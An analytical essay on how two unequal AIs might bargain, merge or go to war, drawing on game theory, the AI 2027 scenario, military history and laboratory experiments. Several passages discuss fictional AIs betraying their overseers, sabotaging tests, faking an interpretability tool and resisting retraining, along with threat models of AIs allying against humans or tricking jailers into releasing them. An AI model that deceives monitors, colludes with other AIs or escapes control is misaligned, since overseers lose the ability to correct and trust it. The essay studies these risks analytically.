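An AI could show its rival a program other than the one it runs. One commenter on cousin_it's post thought that more advanced AIs would find it harder to prove their values to each other. The commenter had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced AIs would go to war, but admitted that this was too strong.

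One reply, from Dai's original argument, is that checking a new AI during construction seems much easier than finding out what an existing AI is running. If the two sides jointly build their successor from scratch in a sealed environment, neither has to trust a copy of the other's code. But they still have to understand what they have built, and inspecting it doesn't reveal whether either side has kept some hardware back.

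Merging is also harder if the AIs are neural networks. Someone who can see all of a network's weights may still be unable to tell what it is trying to achieve, and its goal may be too mixed up with its other abilities to copy separately. If each AI could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, the successor could combine the two evaluations without needing either goal as a formula. AIs built with separable goals might have a competitive advantage because they could merge with one another, but that advantage wouldn't help an AI that already exists without a separable goal. The two AIs would still have to agree on how much each goal should count, and to do that, each would have to learn enough about the other's goal to know what it was giving up.

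A treaty could avoid part of this problem. The two AIs could build an enforcer that protects an agreed division of computing power without understanding what either side wants to do with its share. Such an enforcer would be easier to specify than a combined goal, but both AIs would still have to verify that it would obey the treaty.

### Programs that can read each other

Two AIs can make an agreement without creating a joint AI if each can make its behavior depend on the other's program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

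Suppose war would be worth 72 units to A and 8 to B, and a proposed split would give them 82 and 18. Each could submit a program that keeps to the split if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. Neither gains by changing its program, because any change brings war. Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In this example, that includes every split in the bargaining range.

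The result holds only if each side can read the program that will actually run, neither side can replace or override it afterwards, and the threatened attack happens if the programs don't match. The AIs wouldn't have to expose their whole minds if they could hand the decision to short programs that both understood, but they would then have to prove that those programs controlled their weapons.

Requiring identical text is also fragile, since one extra space could lead two AIs to fight instead of cooperating. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Daniel Filan, who hosts an interview series on AI safety, described a tournament in which open-source programs played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a string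 of text meaning "I will cooperate with you." Filan doubted that this quite made sense, though he thought such simple tricks could be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on its opponent. Researchers have also designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will, so the two can be written differently.

### Revealing hidden strength safely

The original form of program equilibrium assumes that neither player has secrets. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the idea in 2022 to players with private information. In their model, an AI can commit to disclosing its information on the condition that the other side has committed to responding in an agreed way. They proved that, under suitable conditions, players who can make such commitments can reach efficient outcomes.

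This could prevent the war in the earlier example, where B offers only 48 units because it puts the chance that A is strong at 30 percent. Suppose B commits to paying 76 units if A proves that it is strong, and 48 otherwise. A strong A then proves its strength and gets 76 units instead of fighting a war worth 72 to it. A moderate A can't prove this and still gets 48. B's average payoff rises from about 39 to about 44 units.

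In an informal version discussed under cousin_it's post, B could build its promise into a successor while A watched, and A would reveal its advantage only afterwards. Critics replied that even mentioning a hidden advantage gives B a reason to look for one. The advantage might itself be a way to cheat on commitments, in which case B's safeguards would fail when B most needed them. And if B has to reveal its successor's code to make the promise believable, it may give away its own secrets.

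DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid these problems by assuming that the players can reliably disclose information and bind themselves. For their result to apply, A would have to be able to prove its strength without revealing anything B could exploit, or know that B couldn't exploit the information before the promise took effect.

Two AIs could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real one confined to a tiny part of the resources. This would help them settle an honest disagreement about the odds. But a simulation can't include a weapon that one side refuses to reveal, and the weaker side might prolong the preparations while it grew stronger.

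### The race to commit first

The power to make binding commitments can cause wars as well as prevent them. In 2019 Kokotajlo described the "commitment races problem", in which an agent that commits first can force others to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned what the others will do. If several do this at once, their commitments may clash.

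Suppose A can commit to demanding 90 units and B can commit to demanding 26. Those demands add up to 116, so war follows if both commit.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 82, B gets 18 | A gets 74, B gets 26 |
| A commits to 90 | A gets 90, B gets 10 | War: worth 72 to A, 8 to B |

Each side does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 80 percent likely to commit. If both commit with 80 percent probability, neither can gain by changing its plan. War then breaks out 64 percent of the time, even though both sides know the exact odds of victory and a range of peaceful splits is available.

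A's greater capability may not help it in bargaining. If A is faster, it could commit first and make B accept 10 units. But even a crude B could commit before it knew anything about A, and if A was skilled enough to predict that B wouldn't back down, A would then do best to accept 74 units. This works only if A sees the commitment and believes that B can't undo it.

Each program could include a rule for what happens if their demands clash, such as dividing a slightly larger total than war would leave. The terms would have to be only slightly better than war, because generous terms would make tough demands safer. Both sides also have to adopt the rule before they fix their demands, so a race to commit leaves little time to agree on one.

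### The deals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in each an American AI makes a deal with a Chinese one. In one ending, the American developer slows down to make its AI safer and takes over other American companies' resources, which gives it five times the computing power of its Chinese competitor. By July 2028 its AI, Safer-4, serves its American overseers. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly cares nothing for China and offers to betray it.

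Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes on Earth, and would accept the overthrow of China's government for an extra few percent of the resources. The stronger side gets more, as the bargaining model predicts. If fivefold computing power meant fivefold strength, A's chance of winning at *m* = 2 would be 96 percent, and if war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the bargaining range for A's share would be about 77 to 97 percent. The deal also benefits from something the simple model leaves out, which is that the two AIs value different things, so each can give up what it cares about less.

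The two AIs trust each other so little that they design a third, Consensus-1, whose top priority is to enforce their secret treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. A public treaty serves as cover, since enforcing it also enforces the secret one. Both countries then replace their chips with hardware that can run only Consensus-1, working in stages so that they finish at about the same time. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips run only Consensus-1, either side would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other.

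The text is less clear about what happens to the original AIs. It first describes chips that can run only Consensus-1, but a month later the factories are making chips for any AI that complies with the treaty. Safer-4 and its successors also stay in use, so this deal looks more like an enforced split than a merger.

The other ending is closer to Dai's proposal. The American developer races ahead, and its AI, Agent-5, has goals of its own, as does DeepCent-2. After a large arms buildup, both countries agree to replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, that supposedly wants America and China to flourish. Consensus-1 actually inherits the values of the two AIs and has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. *AI 2027* gives no exact shares, but the goals of the Chinese AI's predecessor may also be represented in the world that Consensus-1 builds.

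Agent-5's patience makes a peaceful deal more plausible. It cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach if it settled space a few years later. An AI that would lose a lot from delay would find a long replacement process less attractive.

Several steps are assumptions. According to an appendix, aligning a superintelligent AI to a treaty is impossible today but will be easy once people or AIs know how to align one at all, and monitoring the chip replacement is "tricky." The AIs also have to agree quickly on their relative power, and the governments have to cooperate for months while their old weapons still work.

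The largest gap is how the weaker AI can trust a design that the stronger one helped produce. Earlier in the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The story does not explain how DeepCent-2 would catch a similar trick in Consensus-1.

An episode in the slowdown ending illustrates Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to check than an old one. In June 2028, the Americans ask for DeepCent-2's weights so they can prove it is disloyal, and China refuses because it suspects a ruse. China then runs tests designed by Safer-4, which DeepCent-2 passes, possibly by sabotaging them. The two AIs reach their deal only by designing a new AI. But this is a story by people who already thought such deals were possible, so it doesn't test the claim.

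### Who can take part in a deal

Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to be good at making deals with one another and considers this a danger. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarizes his view that people could not protect themselves by creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals, because the AIs might cooperate closely enough to act as one. Even if they limited one another's power, they could still rule people with no limits on how they did so.

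His colleague Nate Soares explains why people would struggle to join such a deal. Suppose an AI promises half the universe to whoever releases it, and its jailers think there is a 50 percent chance that the promise is sincere. They might value the offer at a quarter of the universe and accept. But if they can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one that makes the same promise, they will release the treacherous one too, so no AI has to keep its word to be released. Their decision has to depend on whether this particular AI would keep its promise.

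*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* similarly argues that people who can't verify a joint successor's values can't be parties to the agreement. It adds that powerful parties can exclude weaker ones without a special ability to read code, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often. Rival colonial powers, for instance, fought each other and still cooperated against the people whose land they took. A commenter objected that AIs whose goals partly match people's might form an alliance around protecting them, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War.

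The same reasoning applies to a weaker AI. If B is only slightly less capable than A, it may be able to check a joint successor or a short program well enough to make a binding deal. If the gap is so large that B can't tell a loyal design from a sabotaged one, it is in the same position as the jailers. A could then offer generous terms and break them, and if B understood this, it would have reason to refuse even an honest offer.

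## The record of wars between unequal sides

States can't inspect one another's minds or build a joint successor, so the history of war shows what unequal rivals do without those options. It is evidence about how often the stronger side wins a war and whether inequality makes war more likely. These are separate questions, because strong states could win nearly every war they fought and still fight few, if weaker states usually gave way first.

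### How often the stronger side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He halved the stronger side's result, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the stronger side was still at least five times ahead. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000. The ratio was about 50 to 1 after halving.

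Multiplying two quantities makes gaps look large. A state with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its troops already passes the threshold.

Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, counts 200 wars between unequal sides up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its success rate fell with each half-century.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
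|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of these defeats the weaker side only survived. However, the table adds up to 141 victories for the stronger side in 198 wars, and the rate for all 200 is 71.5 percent only if the recent wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also count as victories, though the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021.

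Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, a side ten times as strong would win 91 percent of the time. A win rate of 71.5 percent at that ratio would require an *m* of about 0.4, and an even lower one for wars as lopsided as Vietnam. Such low values could mean that war is very unpredictable, or that population times troops is a poor measure of strength.

### Why strong states lose

Arreguín-Toft attributes these outcomes to strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will. Weak sides do this through guerrilla warfare, and strong ones through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. The stronger side keeps its full advantage if both sides take the same approach, but if their approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid that advantage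 and prolong the war until its opponent gives up.

The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but only 37 percent of those in which their approaches differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

Strategy explains little of the decline over time, though. Wars in which the two sides used different approaches grew from 6 percent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent in the second half of the twentieth. At the success rates above, that change would have lowered strong sides' success rate by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by 39. The 37 percent figure also rests on only about 22 wars. Arreguín-Toft mentions other possible causes, including nationalism and the spread of modern small arms. Nationalism has no obvious counterpart between two AIs, but the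 spread of weapons resembles methods leaking from one AI developer to another.

Cianciara raises a different objection in *How the Strong Lose Wars*. A much weaker side can rarely fight any way except as guerrillas, so a strong state should expect this and prepare. If it still uses the wrong strategy, something else must explain why, and Cianciara thinks it is the strong side's goals. In 1999, NATO wanted Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo and achieved that without replacing Yugoslavia's government. Cianciara argues that strong states do worse when they try to remake the loser's political or social system. The evidence is thin, since Cianciara's survey of 1990 to 2008 found only seven very unequal wars that were not classed as civil wars.

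If Cianciara is right, a stronger AI might do better than strong states have. An AI that only wants its rival's chips doesn't have to reform the rival. It could erase the rival's programs and run its own, with no hostile population to govern afterwards.

A stronger AI would find it harder to deal with a rival that hid. Guerrillas need a refuge and people who will supply them. A weaker AI would need machines that its rival couldn't find, and somebody to keep them running. Guerrilla warfare also leaves farms, families and towns in the enemy's hands. France considered guerrilla warfare after its defeat at Sedan in 1870, but surrendered because it might have lost Paris. A weaker AI has no families to protect, so it might be more willing to abandon its data centers and scatter.

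A strong side can sometimes destroy its enemy's hiding places. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and won only after cutting down most of Chechnya's forests, which let its heavy artillery reach the tribes' mountain strongholds. A stronger AI could similarly shut down every machine its rival might be running on, but that would destroy or idle the hardware it wanted to capture.

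### How well measures of power predict the winner

Population and troop numbers may be poor measures of power. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross measures, such as total output, exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Much of what such a country produces goes to its own needs, so Beckley subtracts these costs and compares what is left. His net measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures do. It also improved the fit of the models in most of the published studies he tested it on, although fitting existing data is easier than predicting new cases.

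The distinction matters for AIs because running one takes a lot of computing power. Suppose A has 100,000 chips but needs 70,000 to serve its customers and supervise its own copies, leaving 30,000 for a conflict. B, with 50,000 chips and few other duties, could commit more chips than A.

The capability ratio, the standard measure of relative power in political science, compares two states' shares of military and economic resources. Kenkel and Carroll (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They then used machine learning to combine the same kind of data differently, and the resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes better.

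This is consistent with Arreguín-Toft's figures, because a ratio can be informative at 50 to 1 and almost useless at 2 to 1, and many threats end without either side winning. But an AI deciding whether to attack should still be cautious. Researchers combined measures of states' resources badly even with two centuries of data, and no such record exists for AIs.

### Whether inequality makes war more likely

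Some balance-of-power theorists expect equality to keep the peace, because neither side can count on winning. Power transition theorists instead expect a dominant state to keep the peace, and war to become a danger when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it.

In a 1992 study of pairs of states between 1816 and 1965, the political scientist Stuart Bremer found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Sharing a border had a larger effect on the likelihood of war.

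By Kenkel and Carroll's score, however, conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits also has far more power, according to *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, PoliSciData's short summary of their work. This fits Powell's account of dissatisfied sides, which hold less than they could expect to win by force. If this is right, researchers who look only at the gap in power will get inconsistent results, because the same gap makes war likely in some pairs of states but not in others. The most worrying AI would be a highly capable one that controls little hardware, such as a new system that has just overtaken an older one with large data centers.

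Wars between very unequal states happen regularly. Womack (2015) cites a count of 198 between 1800 and 1999, which matches Arreguín-Toft's table and averages about one a year. Yet weaker states have neither disappeared nor become docile. A world of 50 states contains 1,225 pairs. If half were that unequal and one war broke out each year, a given unequal pair would fight about once in 600 years. But most pairs of states have little to fight over, and two AIs that want the same chips would be more like neighbors with a disputed border.

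The stronger side doesn't always start the fighting. It attacked first in all seven of Cianciara's very unequal wars, but in only 6 of 15 very unequal civil wars. Arreguín-Toft cites the political scientist T. V. Paul, who counted 20 wars that weaker states started between 394 BC and 1993.

Some of these attacks fit the theory of power shifts, in which a side fights now because it expects worse odds later. By 1941, the United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy, so waiting would probably have weakened Japan's position. But power shifts can also pass peacefully, as when Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900. Cases of either kind are too few and too varied to show how often a declining AI would attack.

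### Disputes that never became wars

In March 1939, Germany threatened to bomb Prague, and the president of Czechoslovakia accepted occupation. Arreguín-Toft includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so his count of the stronger side's victories leaves out conquests like this one. Wars happen when bargaining fails, and the weak states most certain to lose have the most reason to concede before a war starts.

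The omission can make strong states look less successful than they are. Suppose stronger states make demands on 100 weaker ones. In 80 of these disputes, the stronger state would win a war 95 percent of the time. Both sides know this, so only 5 of the 80 end in war. In the other 20 disputes, the odds are even, and 15 end in war. Across both groups, the stronger side can expect to win about 12 of the 20 wars, or 61 percent. If all 100 disputes had ended in war, it would have won 86 percent.

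The record can also be biased the other way, overstating strong states' chances, if they attack only the rivals they are most likely to beat. Suppose a strong state has 100 weaker rivals. It attacks the 10 it would beat 95 percent of the time and leaves alone the 90 it would beat only 60 percent of the time. It would then win about 95 percent of its wars, although its chance against a randomly chosen rival is about 64 percent. Lindley and Schildkraut found that before 1900 the side that started a war won more than 70 percent of the time. Attackers may have done well partly because they avoided wars they expected to lose.

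Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so Arreguín-Toft's 71.5 percent is a poor estimate of the chance that a stronger AI would beat a weaker one, even if AIs fought exactly as states do. The same problem affects the findings about peace. If very unequal states seldom fight, it may be because the weaker one has already given up most of what the stronger one wanted.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

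In a few famous cases, very small forces defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the ocean's trade.

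In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to answer the claim that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. The conquerors had far fewer people and resources than their opponents, and he thinks they won because of modest advantages in technology and strategy. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and that his overall opinion was the same.

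Historians give much more weight to disease than Kokotajlo does. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and killed many of its defenders while leaving most of the Spaniards unharmed. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. That is fair, but Afonso held a string of ports, which is a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

Local allies are a stronger reason to doubt that a tiny force beat a huge one. About 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies, many of them enemies or unwilling subjects of the Aztecs. If the other 2 percent were 500 Spaniards, the whole army numbered 25,000. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war. In *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, Gardiner analyzes Aztec power in terms of hegemony and defection, and notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a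 just war and the native people as childlike. Writers with that outlook probably gave the allies too little credit.

The conquerors' use of allies supports Kokotajlo's main point, since a conqueror doesn't need to start with most of the power if it can recruit people who have more. It also makes the cases less relevant to a conflict between only two AIs, where there are no subject peoples to recruit. To do something similar, A would have to win over the people who run B's data centers, or some of B's own copies.

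Atahualpa, Pizarro's prisoner, offered to fill a room with gold in exchange for his freedom. The Spaniards took the gold and then executed him in 1533. This is a simple case of the commitment problem, because once Atahualpa had paid, he had no way to make them keep the bargain.

All three conquests are also famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. An estimate of how often a small, advanced force wins would have to include expeditions like his.

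### How states differ from AIs

Arreguín-Toft leaves out the few wars in which the ratio of forces moved sharply toward equality during the fighting. That makes sense for states, whose populations and armies usually grow slowly, but it removes the cases most relevant to AIs. If B can double its strength in 10 days, as in the earlier example, a war of two or three years could begin with A far ahead and end with B far ahead.

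AIs may also change their strategies faster than humans do. The United States had trained its army for a war in Europe and struggled to adapt it to Vietnam, and guerrilla movements spent decades copying the methods Mao Zedong had used in China. An AI that recognized its mistake might retrain all its copies at once. The wrong strategy would then harm a strong AI less than it has harmed strong states, but a weak AI could change its methods just as quickly.

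Domestic politics explains some of the stronger sides' defeats. In 1975, the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that big nations lose small wars because their survival is not at stake, so the public or rival elites eventually force them to stop. Arreguín-Toft partly agrees, arguing that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war dragged on for four more years and public opinion ended it. An AI under its developers' control could face similar pressure if they objected to the losses or expense. An AI that answered to nobody would not face that pressure, though it might still stop if it had better uses for its chips.

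When states unite, as England and Scotland did in 1707, both populations remain and can separate again. Two AIs might merge so completely that neither remained as a party that could separate. The record of treaties and unions between states may therefore make peace between AIs look harder than it would be, provided the AIs could solve the verification problems a merger involves.

Defeat would also be different for an AI that can copy itself than for a state. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 but could be restored in 1918 because its people were still there. An AI that lost every copy could not come back, but a single hidden copy might be enough to rebuild it. A stronger AI would therefore have more reason than a victorious state to destroy every remnant of its enemy, but it would be less able to tell whether any remained.

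## Laboratory experiments with people of unequal strength

The historical record mostly preserves disputes that became wars. In a laboratory, experimenters can also count the disputes that people settle. They assign strength at random, so strong players aren't, on average, richer, angrier or more experienced than weak ones.

In the usual design, a computer pairs anonymous participants and gives each pair a sum of real money to divide. If they don't agree, they compete for it. Each buys chances of winning, much like lottery tickets, and the winner takes the whole sum. Neither player gets back the money spent on tickets, which represents the cost of war. Each player's chance of winning follows the ratio formula with *m* = 1. Experimenters make one player stronger by selling that player cheaper tickets or by giving each of their tickets more weight.

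### Whether unequal players fight more

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, ran this kind of experiment with 288 participants in Munich, who each played 30 rounds with changing partners. In half of the sessions the two players were nearly equal, with ticket prices of 4 and 5. In the other half the prices were 2 and 7. If both players spent the amounts that maximise their expected winnings, the stronger one would win 56 percent of the time in the nearly equal sessions and 78 percent in the others.

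The experiment also varied how the players bargained. Some pairs received a proposed split that matched these odds, and they usually had to fight if either player refused it. In the other pairs, the players simultaneously named the share they wanted, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize.

| Stronger player's chance of winning | Shares for the stronger player that both should prefer to fighting | Fights with a proposed split | Fights with free demands |
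|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 31% to 80% | 34% | 27% |
| 78% | 60% to 95% | 36% | 53% |

When a split was proposed, the capability gap made no significant difference to how often people fought. The bargaining model predicts this, but it also predicts that nobody should fight. When people could demand any share they wanted, the larger gap doubled the rate of fighting.

The likely reason is that an even split is easy for both players to think of. It lies well inside the range when they are nearly equal. When one is much stronger, it falls outside the range, and the players have to guess which uneven split the other has in mind. Two AIs that had to name their demands without consulting each other could fail in the same way, even without human feelings. The proposal helped most when the players were very unequal, which suggests that very unequal AIs would gain the most from a mediator or an agreed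 formula for dividing resources.

In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013), 180 participants competed in pairs for a prize of 100 units. In half of the sessions, a pair could avoid the contest by agreeing to toss a fair coin for the prize. The toss was worth an average of 50 units to each player, regardless of strength. When one player's spending counted 1.5 times as much as the other's, the contest was worth an average of 36 units to the stronger player, who should therefore have agreed to the toss. When it counted four times as much, the contest was worth 64 units, so the stronger player should have refused.

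The pairs fought 40 percent of the time in the first case, where the theory predicts no fights, and 63 percent of the time in the second, where it predicts a fight every time. The stronger player usually started the fight. Yet even at four to one, both players would have done better with any weighted coin that gave the stronger one a 64 to 96 percent chance of winning, because the contest was worth only 4 units to the weaker player.

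Together, the two experiments suggest that unequal strength leads to fighting mainly when the terms of a settlement don't reflect it. Herbst and colleagues cite a consistent result from an experiment with former allies of equal strength, in which the rate of fighting rose from 24 to 55 percent when the experimenters proposed a 70–30 split instead of an even one. They also cite work by Anbarci and Feltovich, whose players stayed close to an even split even when one of them had a much better fallback. An AI without a human attachment to equal shares might adjust its demands more readily.

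In all of these experiments, the computer enforced every agreement the players made, so the results are about reaching agreements and don't show whether a stronger side would keep its word.

Abbink and co-authors (2019) removed that protection in an arms-race experiment. In each round, both players could buy weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike, which almost wiped out the victim's earnings and ended its ability to strike back. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace. Although hidden strength makes it harder to agree on a split, deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, presumably because nobody could be sure of being ahead, which made a surprise attack riskier.

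### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer's paradox of power is the idea that a player who starts out poorer may not stay weaker, because poorer players put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found support for this idea in 24 experiments with 279 participants. In *The Paradox of Power* (2008), the same economists conclude that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. The richer side pulls ahead only when the conflict is decisive enough.

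The earlier model of arms and production shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose A has 150 units, B has 50 and the winner takes all the output.

| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's spending on arms | 50 | 69 |
| B's spending on arms | 50 | 50 |
| B's chance of winning | 50% | 21% |

At *m* = 1, B puts everything it has into arms, and A puts in the same amount. Adding more would improve A's odds too little to make up for the lost production. B started with a quarter of the resources and can now expect half of the output. At *m* = 4, a modest lead in arms improves A's odds much more, so A puts more into arms, and B has nothing left to respond with. B's expected share of the output falls below a quarter.

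The paradox comes from incentives, so it could apply to AIs too. A weak AI with few other uses for its chips might devote all of them to conflict, while a strong one used most of its chips for other work. But this would not help the weak AI much if a small advantage in attack could decide the war. The experiments also measure how hard each side fights, not whether the two would settle if they could.

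### A long future

The experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, mentioned earlier as evidence that valuing the future can favor war, had 72 participants of equal strength. In each round, a pair had 100 points to share, and each player spent 30 on arms. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points per round. If either chose to fight, 30 points were destroyed and a random draw picked the winner. In every later round, the winner received the full 100 points without spending any on arms, and the loser received nothing.

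The experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue after each round.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs in which both chose to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Peace needs two willing players, so it became rare even though about a third of the players still preferred to split.

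The players were equally strong, but the reasoning also applies to unequal sides, because neither side's chance of winning affects whether war is worthwhile in McBride and Skaperdas's model, as long as a split can give the stronger side a larger share.

The design favors war because a single fight removes the loser forever and the players cannot agree to disarm. Two AIs that could verify each other's disarmament would face a different choice. The amount of destruction is also fixed, however heavily the players arm. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this experiment, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if heavier arming makes a fight more destructive.

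### A stronger player in decline

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested preventive war in the laboratory. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize, scaled here to 100 units, and the other accepted or fought. If they fought, each player lost 20 units, and the winner took the prize in that round and every later one. The player receiving the offer had a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round but only 30 percent in later rounds.

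If the chance of another round was 30 percent, this declining player should have accepted any first offer of at least 73 units. At 70 percent, no offer was high enough, because fighting at once was worth about 213 units over the whole game, while taking the entire first prize and settling for less afterwards was worth about 156.

Seventy-two people took part, 36 in each condition, and played the whole series of matches twice. In the first series, players refused offers at about the same rate in both conditions. In the second, they refused 51 percent of first offers when the future was short and 63 percent when it was long, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for offers of 70 units or more, where the refusal rates were 35 and 61 percent.

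Many players in the short game refused offers because they were too low. The offers averaged 56 units in the first series and 63 in the second, well short of 73. The players making them seem to have been slow to see how much a declining rival needed. A strong AI in decline might similarly attack because its rising rival offered too little, even if the rival could have made an acceptable offer.

In a newer experiment based on the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war, Villeval and co-authors varied the players' economic prospects. Players challenged their rivals most often when prospects were declining and least often when prospects were improving. The researchers' explanation is partly psychological, involving reciprocity and the discomfort of starting a conflict, so this result is harder to apply to AIs than Tingley's.

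### Incentives and human motives

In the four bargaining experiments with Munich students, coin tosses, arming fees and declining power, pairs fought between 27 and 53 percent of the time even when both players could have done better by agreeing. When at least one player could do better by fighting, they fought between 63 and 92 percent of the time. Incentives changed what people did, but they don't explain all of the fighting or restraint.

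Some of the rest is probably due to players' mistakes. Kimbrough and colleagues note that a dislike of inequality should have reduced fighting at both levels of strength, and spite should have increased it at both. Neither explains why there was too much fighting at one level and too little at the other. Random mistakes could explain this, since they can only raise a rate that should be 0% and lower one that should be 100%. The stronger player also had little reason to be careful, because the right choice was worth only 14 units more than the wrong one.

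Understanding also mattered in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 participants said that a longer future had made them more likely to fight and could explain why. Two thirds of these 52 had fought more often in both of the longer games, compared with a fifth of the other 20.

Other results seem more likely to reflect human motives. In Herbst and colleagues' experiment, refusing a proposed split cost both players the same amount of expected money, yet the weaker player refused more often. The weaker player could finish ahead of the stronger one only by fighting, and some people may have been willing to pay for that chance, whereas an AI that cared only about its own resources would not be.

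People also spend too much once a fight begins. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a review in which participants spent more than the theory predicts in 28 of 30 contest experiments. One suggested reason is the pleasure of winning. In the Munich experiment, fights used up between 41 and 58 percent of the prize, while careful players would have used up 35 to 49 percent. If AIs fought more economically, their wars would destroy less, which would narrow the bargaining range.

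*Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) also found that people chose conflict more often when they entered it as part of a group, even though the expected money from fighting was the same. Concern for fairness can fade with practice. In a bargaining experiment with very unequal starting wealth, described in *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?*, rich players became more selfish over time and poor players learned to put up with it.

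AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up some of these habits, and experiments with AI agents can test this directly. An AI that calculated well and lacked these habits would be more peaceful than people in some situations and less peaceful in others. It would accept the proposed splits that a third of the Munich pairs fought over. But in the stronger position in the coin-toss experiment, it would always refuse the coin when refusing was the better choice, whereas the weaker human players avoided a fight in 37 percent of those cases.

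## Matches between AI systems of unequal skill

In the laboratory contests, the stronger player had tickets that cost less or counted for more, but was no more skilled than the weaker player. Competing AI systems do differ in skill, and organizers can repeat a match until luck has little effect on the overall result. In games, organizers can also start the better player with less material and measure how far skill makes up for it.

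### Ratings as chances of winning

Chess players and many AI leaderboards use Elo ratings. A rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, and surprising results change it more. If one player leads the other by *D* points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76.

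The Elo formula is equivalent to either of the main contest functions, depending on how strength is measured. If strength grows tenfold with every 400 rating points, Elo is the ratio formula with *m* = 1. If strength is the rating itself, Elo is the difference formula with *k* at about 0.006. The two functions can therefore describe the same fights.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't quite the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 over 100 games could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. This difference would matter a great deal to the weaker side in a war.

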